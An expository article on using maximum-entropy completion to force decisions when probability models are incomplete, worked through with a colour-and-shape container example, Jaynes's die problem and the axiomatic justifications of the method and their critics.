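# Maximum-entropy completion of incomplete probability models as a way to force decisions

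## Why can known probabilities leave a decision open?

Maximum-entropy completion is a method from decision theory and statistics for choosing an action when the decision maker knows only some of the relevant probabilities. Usually many probability distributions fit what she knows. She adopts the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the possibilities, and takes the action that does best on average under it. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the underlying principle in 1957. Its use in decisions remains controversial because it produces a definite choice even when the evidence alone does not determine one.

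### Expected utility

In decision theory, *states* are things outside the decision maker's control that affect how her choice turns out, and *actions* are the things she can do. Each action leads to some outcome in each state, and the *utility* of an outcome is a number for how strongly she prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Rain has probability 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 whatever the weather, staying dry without it has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0.

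The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The standard theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, so the walker takes the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 8 and 2 instead of 5, 10 and 0, the walker would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4.

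Now suppose the forecast only puts the probability of rain, r, between 0.4 and 0.7. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella is worth 10(1 − r) and taking it is worth 5, so leaving it is better when r is below 0.5. Because the range includes values on both sides of 0.5, expected utility doesn't determine whether the walker should take the umbrella, even though she knows her preferences exactly and a fair amount about the rain.

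She has an *incomplete probability model*, which is a list of possible states with some probability statements that do not fix a single distribution over them. A distribution gives every state a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Each statement is a *constraint*, but not every piece of evidence can serve as one. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) called information "testable" if there is a procedure for deciding whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "There is at least a 90 percent probability that the quantity exceeds 10" is testable. A report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might exceed 100 is not, even if Jones is a good judge, because nobody can check a distribution against it.

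The *consistent set* is the set of all distributions that satisfy the constraints. Much of the literature calls it a credal set, the philosopher Isaac Levi's term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold one fully definite opinion.

### Guessing a colour and a shape

Exact probabilities can leave a decision open, just as the vague forecast did in the umbrella case. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, written in 1988 and put online in 2013) shows this with a container of objects, each black or white and each a sphere or a cylinder. An object drawn at random is black with probability 0.7 and a sphere with probability 0.6, and a person who has not seen it must guess its color and shape. The states are the four combinations, the actions are the four guesses, and the utilities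 are as follows.

| Guess | Black sphere | Black cylinder | White sphere | White cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black sphere | 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Black cylinder | −1 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| White sphere | −50 | −50 | 540 | −50 |
| White cylinder | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |

"White sphere" is a long shot with a very large prize. The other three guesses are small bets.

The two known numbers are *marginal* probabilities, each concerning one feature alone. The utility table requires *joint* probabilities, which concern colour and shape together, and the marginals do not determine them. Finding them also requires a *conditional* probability, the probability of one feature given another. For instance, the probability that an object is a sphere given that it is white equals the joint probability of "white sphere" divided by 0.3. Perhaps all the white objects are spheres, or none are. The guesser also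 has no grounds for assuming that colour and shape are independent.

Only one number is missing, the probability t of "white sphere". Given t, the marginals fix the other three joint probabilities.

| | Sphere | Cylinder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.6 − t | 0.1 + t | 0.7 |
| White | t | 0.3 − t | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

No probability can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.3. Every value in that range gives a valid distribution, so the consistent set is infinite.

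The expected utility of each guess is the sum of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. "Black sphere" gains 10 with probability 0.6 − t and loses 5 otherwise, so its expected utility is 10(0.6 − t) − 5(0.4 + t) = 4 − 15t. The same calculation gives the other three lines.

| Guess | Expected utility | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black sphere | 4 − 15t | −0.5 | 4 |
| Black cylinder | 0.1 + 11t | 0.1 | 3.4 |
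| White sphere | 590t − 50 | −50 | 127 |
| White cylinder | 2.3 − 11t | −1 | 2.3 |

At t = 0 "black sphere" has the highest value, 4. As t grows, its value falls slowly while the value of "white sphere" climbs steeply. The two are equal when 4 − 15t = 590t − 50, which gives t = 54/605, or about 0.089. "Black sphere" is the best guess below that point, and "white sphere" is the best guess above it. The cylinders are never the best guess. "White cylinder" would overtake "black sphere" only at t = 0.425, which is outside the range. "Black cylinder" overtakes "black sphere" at t = 0.15, but by then "white sphere" has a value of 38.5.

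An action is *E-admissible*, another of Levi's terms, if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the consistent set. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, define the E-admissible actions by finding the best action or actions under each distribution and pooling the results. For the container, these are "black sphere" and "white sphere". With more states and actions, a pair of crossing lines is no longer enough to identify them, but the check is still mechanical. It takes one linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem) for each action, according to Troffaes's *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018).

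The lowest and highest values in the table are not enough to find the E-admissible guesses, because the same t applies to every row. All four ranges overlap, but "white cylinder" reaches its maximum of 2.3 only at t = 0, where "black sphere" is worth 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example of how separate ranges lose information. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails each have a probability somewhere between 0 and 1, but the two ranges leave out the fact that the probabilities add up to 1.

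When two actions survive, Decadt and colleagues take this to mean that the model has enough information to rule out the other actions but too little to justify a choice between these two. This differs from a tie, in which a person is indifferent between two options and any small improvement to one of them settles the choice. Adding 0.1 to every entry in the "black sphere" row only moves the crossing point from 0.0893 to 0.0894, and both guesses are still E-admissible.

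The choice depends on whether more than about 30 percent of the white objects in the container are spheres (0.089 divided by 0.3), but the two marginals allow any share from none to all.

### Three ways to respond

The guesser still has to choose one of the two actions. Even if the rules allowed making no guess, with a utility of 0, that option would not be best under any distribution in the set, because the better of the two guesses has an expected utility of at least about 2.7 under each of them. That minimum occurs at the crossing point.

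One response is to gather more data. Pittarelli adds two tables that include the objects' material, either aluminium or plywood. One gives colour and material together, and the other gives material, shape and density. Every plywood object is a sphere, and a tenth of all objects are white and plywood. So at least a tenth of the objects must be white spheres, which puts t at 0.1 or more, just above the crossing point. "White sphere" now has an expected utility of at least 9, and no other guess can exceed 3.4.

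The new data settle the choice because every member of the consistent set now favours the same guess, even though the set is still infinite, with t anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Data that narrowed t to between 0 and 0.2 would have shrunk the set by about as much but left the decision open. Pittarelli also includes figures on price and attractiveness, but these do not affect the decision because the data do not connect them to colour or shape. More information is the least controversial remedy, but joint probabilities for many features, which narrow the set further than those for a few, are harder to collect.

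A decision maker who has no time or money left to collect more data can keep the whole set of consistent distributions and use a decision rule that applies to the set. Several such rules exist, and they select different actions. One rule, which ranks actions only by their lowest expected utility, selects "black cylinder", although that guess is not the best one under any distribution in the set.

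The remaining response is to complete the model by picking one distribution from the consistent set, treating it as if the evidence had supplied it, and maximising expected utility. Pittarelli observes that a strict Bayesian has to do this, because a strict Bayesian holds that rational choice always requires a single distribution. Formally, any member of the set can be used, so the method of picking determines the decision. For example, someone who picks t = 0.05 guesses "black sphere", while someone who picks t = 0.2 guesses "white sphere". *Maximum-entropy completion* picks the one member with the greatest entropy, which for the container has t = 0.18 and makes "white sphere" the choice. The result is a *forced decision*, a choice that the completed model singles out although the constraints alone leave more than one action open.

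Whether picking one member of the consistent set is helpful or a mistake depends partly on what the set represents. The container holds an actual mix of objects, so one member of the set is correct and the guesser does not know which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different kind of example, the probability a person should assign to global warming of more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems reasonable, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would not. In such a case the set may be the most faithful description of what the person believes, with no single correct member, and picking one adds precision that the belief never had.

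Philosophers disagree about whether the open choice is a defect. According to the same encyclopedia article, Jon Williamson argued in 2010 that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis in decision making, and he counted this against them as a model of belief. The article replies that sets were introduced partly to represent people who have no preference either way. That reply seems right about belief, but it doesn't settle what the guesser should say when the object comes out of the container.

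### From Laplace to Jaynes

The idea that missing probabilities can be filled in from ignorance is old. Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, defined the probability of an event as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the number of all possible cases. The cases have to be equally possible, by which he meant that we are "equally undecided about" them. Later writers called this the principle of indifference, or of insufficient reason. A guesser who knew nothing about the container except the four possible combinations would give each a probability of one quarter.

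The principle of indifference breaks down once the guesser learns that the cases are not equally probable. If black objects have probability 0.7, the probabilities of the two black combinations must add up to 0.7, so they cannot be a quarter each. Laplace wrote that when cases are not equally possible, we must first determine their respective possibilities, which he called "one of the most delicate points" of the theory. Someone with an incomplete probability model is in this position, and indifference alone does not determine the missing probabilities.

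A way to compare degrees of ignorance came from telecommunications a century and a half later. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) sought a measure of how uncertain a person is about which of several events will occur, given their probabilities. He set three requirements. The measure should vary continuously with the probabilities. It should increase with the number of events when all are equally likely. And if a choice is split into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole should equal the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. The only formula that satisfies all three, apart from the choice of unit, is minus the sum of p log p over the events, which Shannon called *entropy*. Entropy is zero when one event is certain and greatest when all are equally probable, which is Laplace's case. For four equally probable combinations of colour and shape,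 it is log 4, or 2 bits.

Shannon computed the entropy of known probabilities. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student in statistical mechanics, and by 1956 was calling it the most important work by any scientist since the discovery of the Dirac equation. Jaynes's 1957 paper proposed using entropy to find probabilities that were not given. His method selects the distribution with the highest entropy from all those that fit the available information. If the only information is the list of states, this gives Laplace's equal probabilities. With more information, it gives the most even distribution that the constraints permit, by Shannon's measure.

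Jaynes's 1968 paper connected the principle to decisions. Jaynes argued that in Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, once the losses, the data and the way the data arise are fixed, the only rational basis for choosing among the decisions the theory has not ruled out is the prior probabilities, which describe what a person knows before the data come in. Decision theory would then lack a proper foundation until someone explained where these probabilities come from. He argued that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, whatever their personalities. Maximum entropy gives them a rule for doing so, though he conceded that the rule had shortcomings and did not solve the whole problem.

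Buckley (1985), in *Entropy Principles in Decision Making Under Risk*, applied the maximum-entropy method to decision problems with partly known state probabilities, including problems in which experts give only a range for each probability, and surveyed both criticisms and defences of the method. The justification has changed little since. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, describes the distribution of greatest entropy as "maximally non-committal" about propositions that the evidence leaves undetermined. Using such a distribution to make a decision can still lead to a drastic action. In the container example, it leads to the guess "white sphere", which has an 82% probability of losing under that same distribution.

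## How does maximum entropy fill the gap and pick an action?

Maximum-entropy completion sets t, the container's missing probability of "white sphere", to 0.18. The guesser uses the utilities only afterwards, to compare the four guesses.

### Entropy and relative entropy

Shannon's formula for entropy is −Σ p log p, which gives the entropy in bits when the logarithms have base 2. A state with probability zero adds nothing. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Changing the base multiplies every entropy by the same factor, so it doesn't change which distribution has the highest entropy.

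*Relative entropy* measures how far a distribution p departs from a starting distribution q. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over the states. For the 0.9 coin, starting from a fair coin, it is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.53 bits. This equals the fair coin's entropy of 1 bit minus the biased coin's 0.47 bits. In general, when q gives n states equal probabilities, relative entropy is log n minus the entropy of p. Maximising entropy therefore means staying as close to Laplace's equal probabilities as the constraints allow.

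Someone with a different starting point can minimise relative entropy from there instead. If she already thinks the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, the 0.9 coin is only 0.05 bits away. Relative entropy is not an ordinary distance, because swapping the two distributions changes its value. It is 0.53 bits from the fair coin to the 0.9 coin, but 0.74 bits from the 0.9 coin to the fair one.

### Completing the container

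Each value of t gives one member of the consistent set, and each member has an entropy.

| t | Black sphere | Black cylinder | White sphere | White cylinder | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.76 |
| 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.78 |
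| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.57 |

The entropy peaks where its slope is zero. The slope at t is the logarithm of the ratio of (0.6 − t)(0.3 − t) to t(0.1 + t), so it is zero when the two products are equal. Multiplying them out gives 0.18 − 0.9t + t² = 0.1t + t², so t = 0.18. This value gives the joint distribution that Pittarelli reports.

Under the completed distribution, "white sphere" has an expected utility of 0.18 × 540 − 0.82 × 50 = 56.2. "Black cylinder" is worth 2.08, "black sphere" 1.3 and "white cylinder" 0.32. The margin is wide because 0.18 is about twice the crossing point of 0.089. If the prize for a correct "white sphere" were 200 instead of 540, the distribution would be the same, but "white sphere" would be worth −5 and the guesser would choose "black cylinder".

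The chosen action is always E-admissible, because the completed distribution belongs to the consistent set, but more than one action may tie for best. In the umbrella example, the forecast puts the probability of rain between 0.4 and 0.7. The most even value in that range is 0.5, where taking the umbrella and leaving it are both worth exactly 5, so the choice that was open before the completion is now a tie.

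When the probability range for a yes-or-no question excludes 0.5, maximum entropy gives the endpoint closer to 0.5. In Williamson's example, a sample puts the probability of the next positive outcome between 0.7 and 0.8, so maximum entropy gives 0.7.

### The general solution

Most problems have more than one missing number. Jaynes wrote each constraint as the required mean of a function of the state, Σ pᵢ fₖ(xᵢ) = Fₖ. A marginal probability fits this format. For the container, f is 1 for black objects and 0 for white ones, and its mean must be 0.7.

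Lagrange's method finds the highest point of a function under constraints like these. It adds each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number (its *multiplier*), and looks for the point where every derivative is zero. With natural logarithms, the quantity is

L = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + Σₖ λₖ(Σ pᵢ fₖ(xᵢ) − Fₖ).

Setting its derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

−ln pᵢ − 1 + α + Σₖ λₖ fₖ(xᵢ) = 0,

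and solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ = exp(λ₁f₁(xᵢ) + … + λₘfₘ(xᵢ)) / Z.

Here Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of the exponentials over all states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers must reproduce the required means, which is the condition Fₖ = ∂ ln Z/∂λₖ. Each constraint has one unknown multiplier, however many states there are. An exponential is never zero, so the completed distribution gives some probability to every state that the constraints do not rule out.

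Jaynes's best-known illustration comes from lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, which van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, reexamines. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times, and the average number of spots was 4.5, where an honest die would average 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next toss? Jaynes took the data to mean that the distribution for the next toss must have a mean of 4.5. (Critics have disputed that reading of the data.)

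The only function here is the number of spots n, so pₙ is proportional to exp(λn), and each face's probability is a fixed multiple r of the previous face's. This can also be shown without multipliers. Moving a small, equal amount of probability from faces 2 and 4 to face 3 leaves the total and the mean unchanged. When entropy is at its maximum, neither this shift nor its reverse can raise it, which requires p₂ × p₄ = p₃². The same holds for any three neighbouring faces, so the ratio between neighbours is constant.

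The mean is then 4.5 when 3r⁵ + r⁴ − r³ − 3r² − 5r − 7 = 0. The positive solution is r = 1.4493, the value given in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021), so λ is about 0.371.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy is 2.33 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. Many other distributions have the same mean. A die that shows only 4 and 5, equally often, has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that shows 6 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3 has 0.88.

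Suppose a bet wins 2 if the next toss is a six and loses 1 otherwise. The bet is worth taking if the probability of a six is above one third. The constraint allows any probability from 0 to 0.7, so it does not settle the decision. Under the completed distribution, the bet has an expected gain of about 0.04, so the decision maker takes it.

That margin is small, and a different measure of evenness reverses it. *Logical entropy* is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws give different results. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* gives a formula for maximising it that puts the probability of a six at 0.310, so the bet has an expected loss of 0.07. This distribution is closer to equal probabilities than Jaynes's is in ordinary straight-line distance. Calling a distribution "the most even" therefore means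 little without a defence of the measure used.

Van Enk still uses Shannon's formula but applies it to beliefs about the die's physical chances instead of directly to the six faces, and gets a different answer. A six then has a probability of 0.380, with a standard deviation of 0.214. Only the probability matters for a bet on one toss, but the standard deviation also matters for a bet on two sixes in a row. The probability of two sixes is 0.380² + 0.214², or about 0.19, whereas squaring 0.380 alone gives about 0.14. Jaynes conceded in 1978 that the original solution covers only a single toss, and in general a completed model can only be used for questions about the states included in it.

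Jaynes thought the completed distribution gives some indication of how reliable it is. His 1968 paper uses the example of an impurity atom at an unknown position x in a crystal. Earlier measurements give an average of 0.3 for cos(kx), where k is a constant, and the aim is to estimate sin²(kx), which governs how often the atom reflects a neutron. Maximum entropy gives an estimate of 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and Jaynes concluded that no accurate estimate was possible. If the average is 0.95 instead, the estimate is 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12.

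But the standard deviation comes from the completed distribution, so it depends on the completion being right. If the atom can sit almost anywhere, the constraint alone allows the mean of sin²(kx) to be anything from 0 to 0.91 when the average cosine is 0.3, but keeps it below 0.10 when the average is 0.95. The second estimate is more trustworthy mainly because the data leave little for the completion to determine.

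### Why there is only one solution

The method would be of little use if several distributions shared the greatest entropy. *Non-Monotonic Reasoning on Probability Models* (Schramm and Greiner, 1995) proves that this cannot happen when the constraints are linear and do not contradict each other. A linear constraint fixes a weighted sum of the state probabilities. Constraints on means and marginal probabilities are linear, and those on conditional probabilities can be rearranged into linear form. For example, "60 percent of the white objects are spheres" becomes 0.4 × p(white sphere) − 0.6 × p(white cylinder) = 0.

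If two different distributions both satisfy a set of linear constraints, so does the distribution halfway between them, and its entropy is always greater than the average of theirs. In the container, the distributions at t = 0.10 and t = 0.25 have 1.76 and 1.78 bits of entropy, and their midpoint, t = 0.175, has 1.85. So two different distributions can't tie for the greatest entropy, because their midpoint would have more.

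This argument can fail with other kinds of information. If the walker with the umbrella knows that the probability of rain is either 0.1 or 0.9, the two values have the same entropy, so maximum entropy can't choose between them. Williamson would replace the pair with the whole interval between them, which makes the completion 0.5. If the walker knows instead that rain is more likely than not, the entropy keeps rising as the probability falls towards 0.5, but 0.5 itself is excluded, so there is no maximum. Schramm and Greiner, who use many statements of this sort, solve the problem for fixed values inside the range and combine the results.

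### Equal probabilities and independence

The completed distribution contains information that nobody supplied. Part of it comes from applying Laplace's principle of indifference within the constraints. In an example from Williamson, an experiment has four possible outcomes, and the evidence gives one of them a probability of 0.1. Maximum entropy gives each of the others 0.3.

Symmetry is harder to spot in another of Williamson's examples, where A implies C, B has a probability of 0.9, and "A or B" has a probability of at least 0.95. When B is true, three combinations of A and C are possible, and no constraint distinguishes them, so each gets 0.3. The probability that A is true and B is false must be at least 0.05. The completion assigns exactly 0.05 to that case and splits the remaining 0.05, where A and B are both false, equally between C true and C false. This gives C a probability of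 0.675, although the constraints allow anything from 0.05 to 1.

Schramm and Greiner define this kind of indifference as a rule that states must have equal probabilities if swapping their labels leaves the set of consistent distributions unchanged. They argue that a computer program could otherwise favour one state today and the other tomorrow, with nothing in the constraints to explain the change. Maximum entropy always obeys the rule because only one consistent distribution has the greatest entropy. If that distribution gave two such states unequal probabilities, swapping them would produce a second consistent distribution with the same entropy. The rule takes the list of states as given, and Schramm and Greiner accept that it doesn't help to draw up that list.

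In the container no relabelling of this kind exists, because the colours and the shapes have different marginal probabilities. Maximum entropy fills in the missing number by treating colour and shape as independent, which gives "white sphere" a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Colour alone has an entropy of 0.88 bits and shape alone has 0.97. The entropy of any joint distribution with these marginals is the sum of the two, 1.85 bits, minus its relative entropy from the independent distribution. That relative entropy is 0.09 bits at t = 0.10 and zero only under independence, so the independent distribution has the highest entropy. *Sparse graph limits, entropy maximization and transitive graphs* (2015) treats this as the trivial case of a general problem, in which the known distributions cover overlapping groups of variables.

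A graph can show which variables are conditionally independent in the completed distribution. It has a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. If every path between two variables passes through a third, the completed distribution makes them independent once the value of the third is known. Schramm and Greiner state this rule, and *Credal Networks under Maximum Entropy* (2013) gives the same construction for sets of conditional probabilities. For example, if one table relates colour to material and another relates material to shape, the completion makes colour and shape independent among the aluminium objects and also among the plywood ones.

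The completion treats the guesser's lack of evidence that colour and shape are connected as if it were evidence that they are independent. This assumption can cause serious errors if a hidden connection exists. Adding "colour and shape are independent" to the constraints would change what she knows but not the completed distribution.

### Decisions by default

Schramm and Greiner wanted to reproduce everyday reasoning with words like "normally", and they built their account around the need to decide. They say a system believes a statement if it would choose that statement over its negation when "forced to decide" with no further information. They call this a *default decision* and model it as a probability above one half, so "birds normally fly" becomes "more than half of birds fly". In terms of utilities, this treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. That assumption matters a lot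 in the container example, where "white sphere" is the best guess with a probability of only 0.18.

Sometimes the constraints settle such a question without any completion. Suppose that animals normally do not fly, that birds are animals, and that birds normally fly. Then, in every distribution consistent with these constraints, animals that are not birds normally do not fly. Non-fliers outnumber fliers among all animals, but fliers outnumber non-fliers among birds, so removing the birds takes away more fliers than non-fliers and leaves non-fliers in the majority.

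Schramm and Greiner's main example is what they call a weak version of Simpson's paradox, the puzzle in which a pattern found in separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. If a makes c likely and b makes c likely, it does not follow that a and b together make c likely, although they call that conclusion intuitively obvious. Let a and b be taking drug A and taking drug B, and let c be recovery. Their counterexample then describes 20 patients.

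| | Both drugs | A only | B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Do not recover | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 13 patients who take drug A, 7 recover, as do 7 of the 13 who take drug B. Of the 6 who take both, only 1 recovers. Put in terms of drugs, it isn't so obvious that most patients who take both will recover, because drugs can interact. Even the weaker conclusion, that most patients who take at least one of the drugs recover, can fail. In another counterexample, 7 of 13 patients recover with A and 7 of 12 with B, but only 8 of the 18 who take at least one drug recover.

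Schramm and Greiner compare five systems by the conclusions each allows from the same constraints. The weakest allows only conclusions that are true in every distribution consistent with them. Each assumption added by the other systems rules out some of these distributions and so allows more conclusions.

| System | Does recovery with both drugs follow? |
|---|---|
| Constraints alone | No |
| Constraints and indifference | No |
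| Constraints and independence | No |
| Constraints, indifference and independence | Yes |
| Maximum entropy | Yes |

Indifference fails alone because the table of 20 patients already satisfies it. The two drugs have identical figures, and no patient takes neither.

Under the drawing rule, independence means that taking A is unrelated to taking B, both among patients who recover and among those who don't. The odds of recovery with both drugs are then the odds with A times the odds with B, divided by the odds for patients in general. Suppose 90 percent of all patients recover (odds of 9), but only two thirds of those on A and two thirds of those on B do (odds of 2 for each), perhaps because doctors give the drugs to sicker people. The odds for patients on both drugs are 2 × 2/9, or about 0.44, which is a 31 percent chance of recovery.

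Adding indifference excludes that case. No constraint concerns patients who take neither drug, so indifference splits them evenly between recovery and non-recovery. If recovery is no more common than non-recovery overall, the conclusion follows from the odds formula, because both odds in the product are above 1 and the divisor, the overall odds of recovery, is at most 1. If recovery is more common, the even split means that patients on neither drug form a smaller share of those who recover than of those who do not. Independence then implies that at least one drug is more common among those who recover. The odds of recovery with that drug are higher than the overall odds, so dividing them by the overall odds gives a number above 1, and multiplying by the other drug's odds keeps it above 1.

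The ladder shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on. A doctor who expects the two drugs to work together is assuming an even split among untreated patients as well as no interaction, and may have evidence against either assumption. Maximum entropy includes both assumptions, but even a single conditional probability can also make it imply something about how common the condition is, which indifference and independence leave open. When Schramm and Greiner tried the five systems on benchmark problems collected by the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz, each solved some of them, and maximum entropy solved nearly all.

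Default decisions also do not combine the way ordinary beliefs seem to. Under the completed distribution for the container, the default decision about colour is "black", with probability 0.7, and about shape is "sphere", with probability 0.6. But "black sphere" has probability only 0.42, so the default decision is that the object is not a black sphere. Williamson lists the rule that would join the two conclusions among the standard rules that fail in a logic based on maximum entropy.

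### Withdrawing a decision

If a conclusion holds in every distribution that satisfies the constraints, it still holds when we add a compatible constraint, because a new constraint can only remove distributions. Logicians call such reasoning *monotonic*. Maximum-entropy completion is non-monotonic because it bases the decision on a single distribution. A new constraint may remove that distribution, and the one that replaces it may favour a different action.

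Suppose the guesser learns that at most 5 percent of all objects in the container are white spheres. The completion moves from t = 0.18 to t = 0.05, the highest value still allowed. Guessing "white sphere" is now worth −20.5 instead of 56.2, so she switches to "black sphere", which is now worth 3.25. Learning instead that at least 10 percent are white spheres would have left the completion and her guess unchanged, because t = 0.18 satisfies that constraint and still has the greatest entropy of the remaining distributions.

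A decision can also change while the completed distribution stays the same. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Maximum Entropy*, which describes a reasoning program named PIT, distinguishes this from a change in the set of distributions. Under the completed distribution for Jaynes's die, the next toss is more likely than not to be a 5 or a 6 (probability 0.59). If the die has landed and somebody reports that it did not show a 6, the probability of a 5 is 0.240 divided by 0.653, or 0.37, and the decision changes. The report concerns only this toss, so it does not alter the constraint on the die.

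The drug example shows how much a new constraint can affect a decision. If we know only that two thirds of patients recover on each drug, maximum entropy gives patients who take both a 72 percent chance of recovery. It also implies that 61 percent of all patients recover, a figure that nobody supplied. If we then learn that 90 percent of all patients recover, the chance for patients on both drugs falls to 31 percent, even though the overall recovery rate is higher than maximum entropy had implied.

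## Do consistency requirements single out maximum entropy?

The bet on Jaynes's die was worth taking under Shannon's entropy but not under logical entropy, so anyone who acts on a completion has to defend the measure behind it. In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a defence based on consistency rather than intuitions about evenness. They required any rule for turning constraints into one distribution to give the same answer when the same problem is set up in two different ways. They argued that only maximum entropy, or minimum relative entropy for an uneven starting distribution, meets this requirement.

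### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Their first axiom, *uniqueness*, requires the rule to return exactly one distribution. A rule that favoured the most lopsided distribution would fail for a coin with no constraints, because certainty of heads and certainty of tails are equally lopsided.

*Invariance* means that a new description of the states should only redescribe the answer. If the guesser lists the container's states by shape first and colour second, "white sphere" must keep its probability. (Splitting one state into two is a different kind of redescription, which this axiom does not cover.)

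*Subset independence* applies when the states fall into separate groups. Suppose the guesser knows only that 70 percent of the objects in another container are black. Maximum entropy splits the black objects evenly between spheres and cylinders, and does the same for the white ones. She then learns that 60 percent of the white objects are spheres. This concerns only white objects, so the black objects should stay evenly split.

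*System independence* applies when she has separate information about two systems, such as Jaynes's die with its average of 4.5 and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. She can complete a separate model of each or one joint model with twelve states, and the choice should not matter. In Shore and Johnson's formal version, the joint distribution must be the product of the two separate ones. The probability of heads and a six is then 0.8 × 0.347, or about 0.28.

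### From the axioms to the logarithm

Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, rework the proof in two stages. The first three axioms imply that the rule maximises a sum Σ g(pᵢ). Subset independence makes it a sum, because the shares inside one group cannot depend on what happens in another, and invariance makes g the same function for every state.

The second stage uses system independence. For the die and the coin, each constraint concerns only one of the two, so Lagrange's method gives

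g′(pᵢⱼ) = a + bᵢ + cⱼ,

where i is the face of the die and j is the side of the coin. If the joint probability pᵢⱼ must also equal the product uᵢvⱼ, then g′ has to turn a product into a sum. Only the logarithm does that, among continuous functions and apart from constants. So g′(p) is a constant minus a multiple of log p, and integrating it gives −p log p, plus a term that has the same total for every distribution. The rule is Shannon's.

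Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to “Axiomatic derivation”*, reported a gap in the original proof, which is that the axioms do not imply minimum relative entropy for a finite list of states. They repaired it by adding an axiom that the starting distribution stays the same if new information is consistent with it.

### Common-sense principles

*A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy* (Paris and Vencovská, 1990) derives the same rule from principles for reasoning with probability statements.

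| Principle | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Constraints with the same consistent set give the same completion | "Black has probability 0.7" can replace "white has probability 0.3" |
| Renaming | Relabelling the states only relabels the answer | Calling spheres "type 1" changes nothing |
| Irrelevant information | Constraints on unrelated statements have no effect | The coin's bias leaves the die's probabilities alone |
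| Obstinacy | A new constraint that the completion already satisfies has no effect | Learning that at least 10 percent of the objects are white spheres leaves t at 0.18 |
| Relativisation | Constraints on one case do not affect probabilities within the other | Facts about white objects do not affect the shapes of black ones |
| Independence | If the constraints give only the separate probabilities of two statements within a third, the two are independent within it | Black 0.7 and sphere 0.6 give "black sphere" 0.42 |
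| Open-mindedness | Only states that the constraints rule out get probability zero | "White sphere" cannot get zero in the container |
| Continuity | Small changes in the constraints cause small changes in the completion | An average of 4.51 gives nearly the same die as 4.50 |

Several of these requirements match Shore and Johnson's axioms. Relativisation is close to subset independence, and obstinacy serves the same purpose as the axiom they added in 1983.

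The independence principle deserves suspicion. In the container example, its third statement can be something certain, such as "the object is in the container", and the principle then requires t = 0.18. The theorem can't support that answer, because the answer is one of its premises. Shore and Johnson's product rule has the same effect. The theorems do add a link between cases. Anyone who accepts independence in simple cases like the container, along with the other principles, must also assign probability 0.347 to a six in Jaynes's die problem, which has only one variable and doesn't involve independence.

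### How much independence does consistency require?

The philosopher of physics Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, concluded that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The reasonable part of the requirements, he argued, also allows a whole family of other rules. In Jizba and Korbel's statement of his theorem, the family maximises

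(Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

for some fixed positive number q. As q approaches 1, this becomes a version of Shannon's rule. At q = 2 it gives the same completions as logical entropy. The physics literature knows the family mainly through the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, which give the same completions as each other for any fixed q and the same constraints on means.

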